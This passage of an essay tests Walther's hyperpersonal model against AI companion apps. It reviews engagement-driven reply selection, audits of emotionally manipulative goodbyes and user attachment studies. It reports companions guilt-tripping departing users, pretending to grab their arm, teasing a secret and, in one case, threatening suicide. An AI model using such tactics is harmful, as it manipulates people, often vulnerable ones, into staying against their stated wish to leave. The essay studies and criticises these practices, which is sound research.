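Walther's own field provides good evidence for this view. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, students felt close to a woman who was confiding in them on the researchers' instructions. In a 2010 study, Walther and colleagues asked one member of each online pair (the actor) to make the other like or dislike them while the two discussed hamburgers. The partner's liking for the actor was associated with how often the actor agreed with them, including about their favourite hamburger. The wish to be liked had come from an experimenter, much as a companion's friendliness may come from a line in its persona description.

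On this view, we should define a sender by its function, as anything that selects cues in a way that leads a receiver to attribute them to a partner and think better of that partner. Biologists are used to explanations of this kind. For example, some orchids look and smell so much like female bees that males try to mate with them. This resemblance evolved without any intention, as the flowers that were more attractive to bees got pollinated more often over many generations.

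By this definition, the language model, the company's designers and the user's settings together make up the sender, while the persona is the partner users credit. That seems a fair description, and it preserves much of the theory. We can still ask which cues a companion presents, whether they are more favourable than an unselected set would be, and whether users like the companion more as a result.

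The definition covers too much. Jane Austen selected favourable cues about Mr Darcy, and readers have attributed them to him and fallen for him. Yet few people would call reading *Pride and Prejudice* on an e-reader computer-mediated communication. A defender can exclude novels by requiring that the sender respond to the receiver, as a companion does. But this adds a condition to the definition and makes it depend on responsiveness rather than self-presentation.

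The functional definition also overlooks that people who select what to show leave something out, which the receiver may discover later. That discovery can make a first meeting disappointing, as it may have for some of Antheunis's speed-daters. Companions also disappoint people, by forgetting a sister's name or changing overnight after an update, but then the product has failed or changed. The user hasn't discovered what the nurse was really like all along. If there is nothing of that kind to discover, a flattering impression of a persona could last much longer than one of a person, and the hyperpersonal model gives no basis for predicting when it would end.

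A personal stake is harder to do without, because it affects what messages mean. *Considering the Context to Build Theory in HCI, HRI, and HMC* (Gambino and Liu, 2022) reviews research that treats messages as attempts to achieve goals. A speaker has a main goal, but other concerns constrain how they pursue it. People who give advice, for instance, often also try to protect the relationship, because the other person wants to be appreciated and doesn't like being told what to do. A friend who says that your novel isn't ready takes a risk, so you can infer that they think the matter is important. A companion takes no such risk when it says the same thing. The user also can't learn much from its praise, because it had nothing to lose by withholding it.

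Users can supply the missing stake themselves. The people who felt guilty about neglecting their Replika had attributed to it needs and feelings that they could hurt, and for them its messages may have meant what a friend's would. The functional definition covers this well because it depends only on what the receiver attributes to the partner. But it doesn't distinguish someone who is right to think that a partner cares about them from someone who is wrong. That may be good enough for predicting how close the two will feel after fifteen minutes, but it is a serious omission in an account of what they stand to lose by relying on that partner for years.

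Finally, a sender who can't be found out has less reason to limit exaggeration. A man who hopes to meet someone might take three years off his age in a dating profile, but he is unlikely to take off thirty. Human self-presentation is selective partly because the truth limits it. A companion's persona can be as patient and devoted as its description makes it, and no user will ever meet it offline and see it behave differently. Its limits come instead from what users will believe, what the software can keep up, what the law allows and what the company chooses to sell.

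## Engagement as a substitute for wanting to be liked

In Walther's theory, people choose what to show of themselves because they want to be liked. It is hard to say whether a companion wants anything, but the company behind it may choose or train its replies because they keep people talking. This is engagement optimisation, which means adjusting a system so that people use it longer or return more often. If it has the same effects as wanting to be liked, the theory's account of the sender needs only a small change.

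Critics of companion apps often run three claims together:

- A company earns more when people use its companion more.
- The company trains the system, or selects its replies, on a measure of use.
- The resulting behaviour makes people use the companion more, or grow more attached to it.

Each of these three claims could be true without the others. A bar earns more when customers stay late, but this doesn't show that the owner has told the staff to keep them there, or that the staff could do so if they tried. The evidence for the claims also comes from different products, and nearly all of it concerns typed conversation. The MIT and OpenAI trial did use voice, but it did not test a system that its developers had tuned to increase use.

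### What a longer conversation is worth

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes the business models of six companion apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, so every extra minute of use could bring in revenue. They also sold premium features, as did Character.AI and Replika. Flourish, a wellness app, had neither advertisements nor premium features. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

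Limits on free messages also give companies a reason to prolong conversations. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman said that her AI boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO would angrily block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

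The incentive to keep users talking is weaker under a flat subscription. Someone who talks for three hours a night pays the same as someone who talks for ten minutes, but costs the company more in computing. Character.AI had millions of users and still lost money every month. A company that relies on subscriptions should care more about whether users are still paying next month than about how long they talk tonight.

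### How Chai chose its replies

The clearest evidence that a company selected replies on a measure of use comes from Chai's own developer. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out to make a chatbot that people would talk to for longer and come back to. They used GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, and proceeded in five steps:

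1. They trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.
2. They collected 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a chatbot's reply, and recorded what the user did next.
3. They labelled the replies automatically. Under the main scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, such as two.
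4. They trained a second, smaller network, called a reward model, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
5. When a user wrote something, GPT-J generated four possible replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

The reward model estimates R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h), the probability that reply r will earn the label "engaging" (y = 1) after conversation history h. The app sends the candidate with the largest R. This last step doesn't change GPT-J, because the reward model is only used to choose among replies GPT-J has already generated. The method doesn't require asking users whether they liked anything.

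In live tests on Chai's users, even this light form of selection raised the average number of messages a user sent per conversation by about 51% with a reward model trained on 12 million examples. The largest increase was about 70%.

A more revealing 30-day test compared reward models that predicted different things, including whether the user would ask the app to replace the reply. Asking for a replacement is a sign of dissatisfaction, so not asking is a rough sign of approval. The figures are changes relative to having no reward model.

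| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

On this app, selecting replies for continued talk produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points, so chance could explain the difference between 24.7% and 30.3%, but the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice the combined margin.

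These figures describe a text-based system from 2023 and don't show how Chai selects replies now. The method would also be awkward for a voice companion, which has little time to generate four replies and discard three. Irvine and colleagues found that an extra second of delay shortened even typed conversations by 3%. But a developer could avoid the delay by using the reward model's scores to train the language model beforehand, and the researchers describe their work as a first step towards this.

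### A usage metric and a jealous persona

xAI's Grok app includes companions that talk. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin cite two people who said that in meeting after meeting Musk had championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

The newspaper also obtained the instructions for Grok's companions. Those for Ani, an animated female character, told it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive of the user. Instructions for another companion told it to ask a fun question or tell a random story if the conversation stalled.

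This is good evidence that xAI's leadership watched usage closely and that somebody wrote personas to hold people's attention. It doesn't show that xAI trained Grok to maximise those seconds, which would be equivalent to what Chai did. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The evidence is weaker still for Replika, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Character.AI, because it concerns how the companies make money and what their companions write, not what developers trained the companions to do.

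Designers and regulators push in the other direction. Flourish is marketed as a wellness product, and its replies to departing users (described below) are consistent with that. In *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) note that in late 2025 China's internet regulator released draft rules for humanlike AI services that included reminders of how long a user had been on the service.

### Holding on without a usage target

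A companion that ends every message with a question was not necessarily optimised for engagement, since systems that nobody sells as companions do much the same. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark, or standard test for AI models, built from Reddit posts about companionship with chatbots. The benchmark has 368 messages a user might send, covering 31 kinds of behaviour, such as saying that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them.

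The researchers sent each message to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, all general-purpose models. A fifth model, Qwen-3, then graded the replies for traits that reinforce companionship, including excessive agreement, humanlike claims and attempts to keep the user talking. It also graded them for traits that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting human support or pointing out that the chatbot is a program. Reinforcing traits were more common than boundary-maintaining ones in all four models, most clearly in Gemma-3 and least in Phi-4.

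INTIMA used only text and had no human users, so it shows what these models wrote in 2025, not how the replies affect people. It does show that models can write replies that encourage longer sessions without companies aiming for that. Kaffee and colleagues think the behaviour comes from the ordinary training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) suggests a more specific cause. Developers typically train models on which replies people prefer in brief, isolated conversations. This rewards something close to being liked, at least for a moment. For many general-purpose models, "wanting to be liked" may therefore describe what training selects for better than "wanting to be used".

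### What happens when the user says goodbye

While a user is happily chatting, it is hard to tell whether an AI companion is good company or is using a tactic to keep them talking, because both prolong the conversation. The difference is easier to see when the user says goodbye, because they have just said they want to stop.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how the six apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes, 200 for each app. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by inducing guilt, ignoring the goodbye or hinting at a secret. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish.

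Chai is the only one of these companies whose published research shows it selecting replies to make conversations longer, yet it had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes among the five apps that sold premium features. This would be surprising if selecting replies that way were the main cause of such goodbyes, although Chai may have changed its methods since 2023 and the apps host different characters. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or some side effect of training.

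To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults type to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied Jessie's answer, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's answer | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A kind goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |
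| Surprise that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint that they haven't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab their arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A wish to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

Every manipulative answer kept people longer than the kind goodbye did. Curiosity explained some of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

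A further experiment with 1,160 people tested only the "one more thing" answer. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people who received it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who received a kind goodbye. It worked equally well after a five-minute conversation and a fifteen-minute one, so it didn't depend on much of a relationship.

These experiments provide strong evidence about use over a few minutes, but none about attachment. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so some may have been in no hurry to go. Outside the laboratory, most conversations end without a goodbye, and only 11.5% of Flourish conversations contained one. People may say goodbye more often to a companion that talks, because hanging up on someone in silence feels ruder than closing an app, and politeness may keep them longer when the companion objects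 to their leaving. This is a guess, since all the participants typed.

Clinging can also make people want to leave. Another 1,137 people each read one of these answers in an exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. A plain goodbye scored 46 out of 100, the plea 70 and the grabbed arm 74. "One more thing", the most effective way of keeping people, scored 43, no worse than the plain goodbye.

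The people Chen and Hiniker interviewed described longer versions of the same thing. They had used Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT, Grok and other systems, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their text chats. Some said the companion always asked another question. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt the decision.

Another woman wanted to leave a possessive AI boyfriend on Character.AI, and the character threatened suicide. She said this left her scared to try an AI relationship again, so it is hard to see the threat as successful engagement optimisation. Another user had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, and that persona may explain the threat better than any business target. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold on tightly", but interviews and chat excerpts can only show how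 companions behave, not whether anyone designed them to behave that way.

### Liking it less and missing it more

Kirk and colleagues ran the best experiment on whether a companion's apparent eagerness for a relationship affects users' attachment to it. They controlled the behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity as it generates text. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the model warmer, more personal and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences, while a negative number made it cold and formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

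The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one setting. Participants talked to the model about either personal matters or political issues for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers did not vary voice.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Sadness that the week's conversations were over averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and increased more steeply over the month. Yet participants felt less understood over time, and four weeks with a relationship-seeking model had no measurable benefit for their emotional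 or social health.

Liking and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Lai and Cheon found something similar among 16 users of Soul, a Chinese social app with an AI boyfriend. Many of the women thought his instant declarations of love and early pet names were inauthentic, because they expected a relationship to develop gradually.

Kirk and colleagues also examined how each participant's liking and sadness at parting changed over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Liking rose while sadness fell for 14%, and liking fell while sadness rose for the remaining 23%, a pattern they interpret as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one would produce one additional case of this pattern.

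"Dependency" may be too strong a word for this. The classification used only the direction of each trend, however slight. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad that something is ending without wanting more of it. Everyone followed the same timetable, so the trial couldn't show whether a warmer model makes people talk for longer. It found that people who had used a warmer model rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. This is better evidence of wanting more, although it is a prediction and not behaviour.

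Nobody trained the model in this trial to increase use, either. The experiment shows how relationship-seeking behaviour can affect people, whatever its source.

### Three ways to say goodnight

Suppose a user says she is tired and wishes her companion goodnight. The system has generated three possible replies and must choose one. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Possible reply | How much she would like the partner (0–10) | Chance of a longer session |
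|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight. I hope the interview goes well tomorrow." | 8 | 10% |
| "Sleep well. Oh, there's one thing I've never told you." | 7 | 60% |
| "Please don't go. I hate it when you leave me." | 3 | 25% |

The kind goodnight would do most to make her like the speaker, followed by the secret and then the plea. The secret would do most to prolong the session, followed by the plea and then the goodnight. Somebody who wanted to be liked would therefore wish her luck with the interview, while a system that selects for session length would mention the secret.

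A company could try to balance being liked against session length. Suppose it scores both from 0 to 1, gives liking a weight of w, and gives session length the remaining 1 − w. The kind goodnight then scores 0.8w + 0.1(1 − w), and the secret scores 0.7w + 0.6(1 − w), so the goodnight scores higher only if w is greater than 5/6. Even a company that cared twice as much about being liked as about session length (w = 2/3) would choose the secret, because it lowers the liking score by only 0.1 and raises the session score by 0.5.

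The order in the last column follows the results of De Freitas and colleagues, but the liking scores are partly guesswork. Their participants found the "one more thing" answer more manipulative than a plain goodbye, which suggests some loss of goodwill. If that loss were more than one point, the balance would shift towards the goodnight.

Earlier in the evening, the two rankings would probably agree much more often. If the user had just mentioned her interview, asking what the job was would be likeable and would keep the conversation going, while a bored "OK" would do neither. A system selected for use can therefore behave for hours as if it wants to be liked, and the difference appears when she wants to stop.

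### Where the prediction fails

The hyperpersonal model suggests that senders will hide their faults. Most people would leave jealousy, neediness and a taste for arguments out of a dating profile. But a system selected for how much people use it should leave these traits out only if they drive people away faster than they draw them in. In the goodbye experiment, anger made people send more messages, and someone at xAI deliberately wrote jealousy into a persona. So an unattractive cue from a companion isn't necessarily a failure of self-presentation.

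The model is also misleading about when a companion will make the most effort. People make the most effort when they are making a first impression or particularly want to impress someone. Selecting companions for longer sessions instead favours effort at the points where sessions tend to end, such as at bedtime or when the conversation flags. The user may therefore get the most intense displays of feeling when they are least useful to her.

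The most serious mistake would be to infer liking from use. That inference is reasonable when two people who are free to leave talk until two in the morning, but it is unsafe with a companion. In Chai's results, the replies that most lengthened conversations did least to bring people back. Finding that people talked longer to a companion than to their friends would therefore not establish a hyperpersonal effect, because the extra time might come more from curiosity or politeness than from a favourable impression.

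The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests a gap in Walther's theory more than a false prediction, because the theory is not about attachment. If it were extended to attachment, one would naturally expect liking and attachment to rise and fall together, but for more than a third of participants, liking and sadness at parting moved in opposite directions.

### People cling too

A defender of Walther's model could object that people also flatter, sulk and try to keep their friends from leaving, so if the model applies to needy people, it should also apply to software that behaves the same way. For example, a good host says "You're leaving already?" to a departing guest. De Freitas and colleagues count a version of this remark as manipulation, and it made up about a third of the manipulative replies in their audit.

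This is a fair criticism of the audit, which counts mild courtesies together with threats meant to stop someone leaving. It is less persuasive as a defence of the theory. A host who keeps urging guests to stay has to stay up too, and will notice if they stop accepting invitations. Most needy people want to be liked and are going about it badly. A company, by contrast, can measure how many users each kind of goodbye keeps and how many it loses, and may decide that keeping some is worth losing others.

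A better defence is that not all companies select for longer sessions. A system trained on people's preferences, or selected as Chai's was to avoid replies that users reject, is shaped to please users. Walther's account of the sender should therefore describe it fairly well, even if the system has no desires. The account also partly fits a system selected for whether users return after a month, because people seem to come back when they were content with the replies.

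Tuning for well-being might instead favour a companion that disagrees with the user or tells her to go to bed. Users might like such a companion less at first. The trial is somewhat encouraging, since people came to find the cooler versions more engaging over time.

Long use is not always a sign that something has gone wrong, either. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who used AI for companionship. The relationship had intensified for some, but others kept it steady or gave it up. Many valued being able to talk to the AI when nobody else was available. One described waking in the night, unsure whether they were having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, and being glad of something that could talk them through it. A long session may have been what this person needed, but a system that selects for session length would not score it any higher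 than an equally long session with someone who kept trying to end the conversation.

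## Feedback: does the loop close when one side is a machine?

Feedback, the last process in the hyperpersonal model, concerns how liking might grow as each person lives up to the other's impression of them. This differs from longer use, since a company can get people to talk to its companion for longer without making them like it more. Software can clearly do some of what feedback requires, because a language model usually responds warmly to a warm user. It is much harder to establish whether these exchanges build on one another.

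### A photograph and a telephone

Walther took this mechanism, behavioural confirmation, from a 1977 experiment by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid. Male students each talked by telephone to a woman they had never met, after seeing a photograph that supposedly showed her. The photographs were actually of other women, some attractive and some unattractive, and the researchers assigned them at random. Judges who listened to recordings of the women's half of the conversations found the women friendlier and more sociable when the man had seen an attractive photograph.

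The women knew nothing about the photographs, so the difference must have come from how the men talked to them. Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, describe how this happens. A man forms an expectation, conveys it in how he speaks, and rewards the woman when she responds as he expected. Most later experiments on behavioural confirmation also used the telephone. This part of the hyperpersonal model therefore never depended on text, so a companion that speaks poses no special difficulty for it.

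The process can also make people less pleasant. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, found that people were more hostile towards a partner who expected them to be hostile. They remained more hostile in a conversation with someone else only if they had come to see hostility as part of their own character.

People can also see the behaviour they expect in someone without changing how that person acts. *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* (1986), a review in *Science*, separates selective processing of information from acting in ways that draw out the expected behaviour. A man who thinks he is talking to a charming woman may hear charm in an ordinary remark. The 1977 experiment ruled this out by using judges who heard only the women's side of the conversation and had no photograph. Research on companions has mostly relied on users' reports, which can't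 separate selective processing from behaviour the user has drawn out. Critics also think psychologists have exaggerated the power of self-fulfilling prophecies in everyday life, where people's expectations of each other are often accurate.

### Becoming what you pretend to be

Feedback may change how people see themselves as well as how they behave. *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* (Carr, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines identity shift as the change in a person that follows from deliberately presenting themselves in a certain way through a medium.

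Gonzales and Hancock (2008), in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, asked people to answer four questions about themselves as if they were either extraverts or introverts. Some wrote in a blog that anyone online could read. Others wrote in a private document, which they thought a graduate student elsewhere would analyse later. On a personality test afterwards, bloggers who had played extraverts rated themselves as more extraverted than bloggers who had played introverts. The private writers showed no such difference. The bloggers had also identified themselves, while the private writers stayed anonymous, so the audience may not fully explain the result.

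Nobody replied to the blogs, which was a problem for the hyperpersonal model because feedback may be unnecessary if presenting oneself is enough to cause the shift. Walther and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in which some people received feedback that matched the personality they had performed. Feedback strengthened the shift among bloggers. It also affected people who wrote in private, who received it from a computer rather than a reader.

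A person talking to a companion is in much the same position as those private writers, since only software responds. Walther and colleagues pointed out that computer feedback lay outside the hyperpersonal model, but their result suggests that this half of the loop can work without a human partner, so someone whose companion treats them as brave might come to feel braver.

The parallel has limits because the participants were told to perform a single trait. Users seem to try less hard to impress a machine than to impress a person, so feedback has less of a performance to reinforce. Role-play may be an exception, because a user who plays a confident lover every night is deliberately presenting a self.

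### Where the user's words go

Suppose a woman believes her companion cares about her and tells it, "You always know when I'm low." The language model uses her words as part of the input for its reply, which might include thanks for the compliment and a question about what has happened. She hears concern in the question, which confirms her belief, and she responds more warmly.

In the 1977 experiment, a man's expectation had to change how a real woman behaved. A companion has a default manner and a persona but no earlier life in which it treated people differently, so it may confirm an expectation more readily than a person would. That confirmation is also weaker evidence, because a system that adapts to whatever users assume will confirm mistaken assumptions as well as correct ones.

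A user's words can affect later replies by three routes, which people often run together.

| Route | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation within a conversation | The text the model is currently working from | Until the software drops that text from the prompt |
| Stored memory | Notes that the software copies into later prompts | Until someone deletes the notes or the software stops finding them |
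| Retraining | The language model's parameters | Until the company changes the model again |

*The AI Amplifier Effect* repeats a claim from earlier research that users' messages continuously train their AI partner. This is misleading, because companies that retrain a model on users' conversations do so later, and normally mix each person's messages with those of many others. The feedback loop with an individual user depends mostly on the current conversation and the saved notes.

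Adaptation affects style as well as content. Reissman's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports Arelí Rocha's observation that Replikas tend to take on their users' typing style and sentence structure, including slang and typos. People also adapt their style to the person they are writing to. Walther and colleagues cite an experiment in which men wrote more like women, and women more like men, when they thought their partner was the opposite sex.

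The men in the 1977 experiment could convey their interest through their tone of voice, but a modular voice companion responds only to the user's words, which can limit this kind of feedback.

A companion also need not return the behaviour it receives. One woman interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* often bullied her companion over small things and enjoyed its constant apologies. Snyder and Swann's participants became more hostile when their partners expected hostility, whereas her companion became more submissive. A designer can build a system that returns affection but not abuse, so the loop may reinforce affection without reinforcing hostility.

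### How responsiveness strengthens the loop

Two equations make it easier to see what the designer controls. They are an invented illustration, not part of Walther's theory, and nobody has estimated the numbers. Let x be the user's regard for the partner, and y the warmth of the partner's behaviour:

x = a + g·y

y = b + h·x

The regard that the user brings to the relationship is a, and the warmth that the partner shows to anybody is b. The number g is how strongly the partner's warmth raises the user's regard, and h is how strongly the partner's warmth follows that regard. Replacing y in the equation for x gives x = a + g·b + g·h·x, which rearranges to:

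x = (a + g·b)/(1 − g·h)

Now set a and b to 1 and g to 0.5, and vary only h.

| h | User's regard (x) | Partner's warmth (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 2.73 | about 3.45 |

The user is equally easy to please in every row. Regard rises because a warmer user gets a warmer partner, which makes the user warmer again. As long as g·h is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the total levels off. Between two people, h depends on what the other person feels and how much they show. With a companion, the designer sets h through the training, the persona description and the memory software.

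In the model, strong affection can also arise without a loop. A companion with h = 0 and b = 3.45 would show every user the same strong affection, however much they liked it, and the user's regard would still be about 2.73. To tell this companion from the responsive one, researchers would have to change something and measure the effect. If an outside event raised a by 1, the user's final regard would rise by 1 with the unresponsive companion, but by about 1.82 with the responsive one.

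Kleinert's participants read answers fixed in advance, so h was zero, and closeness still rose. Growing closeness is therefore not evidence of a loop either. Kirk and colleagues set their model's warmth for each group, which mainly changed b. They also found that the warmest version put people off, so more warmth lowers regard beyond some point. The equations leave this out because they treat g as constant.

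### Four weeks with a plain chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (*How AI Companionship Develops*, 2025) followed users for long enough that a feedback loop might appear. They surveyed 303 Americans who used Replika or Character.AI, then asked some of them to chat once a week with an unfamiliar text chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on GPT-4.1, with a short instruction to be a companion that listens and responds. From the second week, the software also gave it the participant's earlier conversations. The study had 110 participants in the first week, and 84 remained by the fourth.

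After each chat, participants rated Study Bot on the same questions they had already answered about their own companion. The table shows the average difference between the two ratings on some of these measures. A positive number means their own companion scored higher.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
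| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Expected distress at losing access | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The gap between Study Bot and people's own companions widened in week 2 on 16 of the 22 measures, then began to close in week 3. Hwang and colleagues conclude that perceptions of the two had converged by week 3, but this is true only compared with week 2. On attachment and relationship intensity, the gap was slightly larger in week 3 than after the first chat, and only a little smaller by week 4. Depth of disclosure shows a clearer change over the month, while expected distress, which is central to attachment, hardly changed.

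Hwang and colleagues project that the two sets of ratings would mostly match after five to eight sessions. They fitted a curve that falls and then rises, which is bound to close the gap eventually. Extended further, the same curve would predict that people prefer Study Bot to their own companion. The researchers also acknowledge that less engaged people were more likely to drop out, so some of the recovery may reflect who stayed.

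The first week's result may be more informative. After one conversation, participants rated Study Bot's intelligence almost the same as their own companion's, and people who thought highly of their own companion tended to think highly of Study Bot. There had been no time for a loop to form. In the model's terms, these users arrived with a high *a*, perhaps built up with another system.

The survey hints at influence in both directions. Hwang and colleagues tested a sequence in which users' ideas about a companion lead to a sense of relationship, then to engagement and disclosure, and finally to attachment. When they swapped the two middle steps, about half of the statistical paths were no longer significant, but the rest stayed significant. That would make sense if relationship and engagement strengthened each other, but the evidence is weak because the survey asked about everything at one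 time.

### Thirty relationships and a mirror

*The AI Amplifier Effect* reports interviews with 30 people, most of them women, found through the Chinese social platform Rednote. Their intimate relationships with AI had lasted between one month and almost five years. They wrote personas, refined prompts, comforted companions whose replies expressed jealousy or insecurity, and held them to their promises. The paper describes a self-referential loop in which this work shapes the replies, the replies shape the user's feelings, and the feelings motivate more work. Even a companion's objections arise within limits that the user has set or allowed.

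In an extreme case, one woman modelled her companion on a man who had rejected her, and wrote in its description that he didn't like her. When she asked if she could be his girlfriend, the companion said no, and she felt rejected again even though she had written the answer herself. The men in the 1977 experiment, by contrast, didn't know they were producing the behaviour they expected.

Other users tried to get out of the loop. Six emptied their prompts because they wanted an independent partner, and one said that even giving it a prompt felt like bullying. But clearing the prompt doesn't remove the user's influence if the software still supplies old conversations or saved notes. One of the six had a conversation history of more than five million words. Anything the software drew from it would reflect at least months of her own writing as well as the companion's.

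The paper's central claim is that the loop intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. A woman who had left a violent partner gave her companion his personality, then gradually reshaped it into a guide. She said she had become calmer at work. The woman who bullied her companion said she had become more selfish. Her therapist, who had suggested talking to an AI, later advised her not to rely on it too much.

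The claim is plausible but hard to test with interviews. Nobody measured these people before their relationships began, so the researchers had to infer their starting point from later interviews. Almost any outcome would fit the claim, because improvement could be explained as the AI amplifying a wish to heal, and decline as the AI amplifying avoidance. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to classify people before they started and predict who would do well.

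*The AI Amplifier Effect* also calls the technology "agnostic", meaning that the direction of its effect depends on the user. Even if this is right, the company decides how much the technology magnifies differences between users. In the two-equation model, two users whose starting regard differs by 1 finish 1 apart if h is zero, and about 1.82 apart if h is 0.9.

### Confiding more and feeling worse

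Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, that among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, those who confided more were doing worse. In human relationships, the people who confide most are often doing best, and one might expect the same with AI companions if disclosure and warm replies reinforce each other.

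The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app, and 237 of them donated chat histories. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe the relationship. Those who chose companionship reported lower well-being than the others. Greater willingness to disclose was associated with slightly higher well-being among people with a different main purpose (a coefficient of 0.08), but with lower well-being among those who mainly wanted companionship (about −0.30).

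That contrast depended on how the researchers identified companionship. When they used people's descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated purpose, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Of the conversations with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. This suggests that people disclose more when they are suffering, because they have more painful things to confide and more reason to seek comfort. Zhang and colleagues accept that low well-being may lead to companionship use and disclosure, as well as result from them. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), mentions only the second possibility. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers suspect that part of the problem is that chatbots can't share personal information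 in return as people do.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study that followed people for a year and found signs that loneliness may lead adults to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. This loop would differ from Walther's because it would run between the user's loneliness and their use of chatbots, and it could operate even if the user never came to admire the companion.

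Zhang's results don't count against a feedback loop, because the study measured well-being rather than closeness. Someone could grow fonder of a companion while their life got worse. People who had used Character.AI for longer did use it more intensively, which the researchers say is consistent with a reinforcing cycle. But the same pattern would appear if people who never liked the app had stopped using it.

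### When the company changes the partner

Software updates that change how a partner behaves offer a rough test of what users are attached to, because the app is otherwise the same and leaves them as much to imagine as before. If missing cues were enough to sustain the attachment, users should fill in the gaps again and carry on. If they had become attached to the particular way their partner responded, they should notice the change and mourn.

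Many users mourned when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, after Italy's data protection authority imposed a ban. According to Reissman, users described their companions as "lobotomized", and forum moderators posted mental health resources. Some users urged others to be gentle and tell their Replikas that the scripted messages were not their fault. Blaming the company let them keep their good opinion of their companions, as it did with Replika's other scripted messages.

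Interviewees in *The AI Amplifier Effect* protected the relationship by explaining away their companions' memory lapses. One blamed a companion's patchy memory on a bad day. Another invented a car crash and amnesia to avoid admitting that the software had lost the earlier conversation. Such selective interpretation can sustain a user's regard for a while after the partner has stopped confirming it.

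A user's sense of talking to the same companion doesn't always survive a change in its manner. One woman felt that she couldn't find her companion any more after an update changed his style. She had saved their conversations on her own computer, but evidently that was not enough. Another woman said it was as though a customer service representative had taken over her lover's face.

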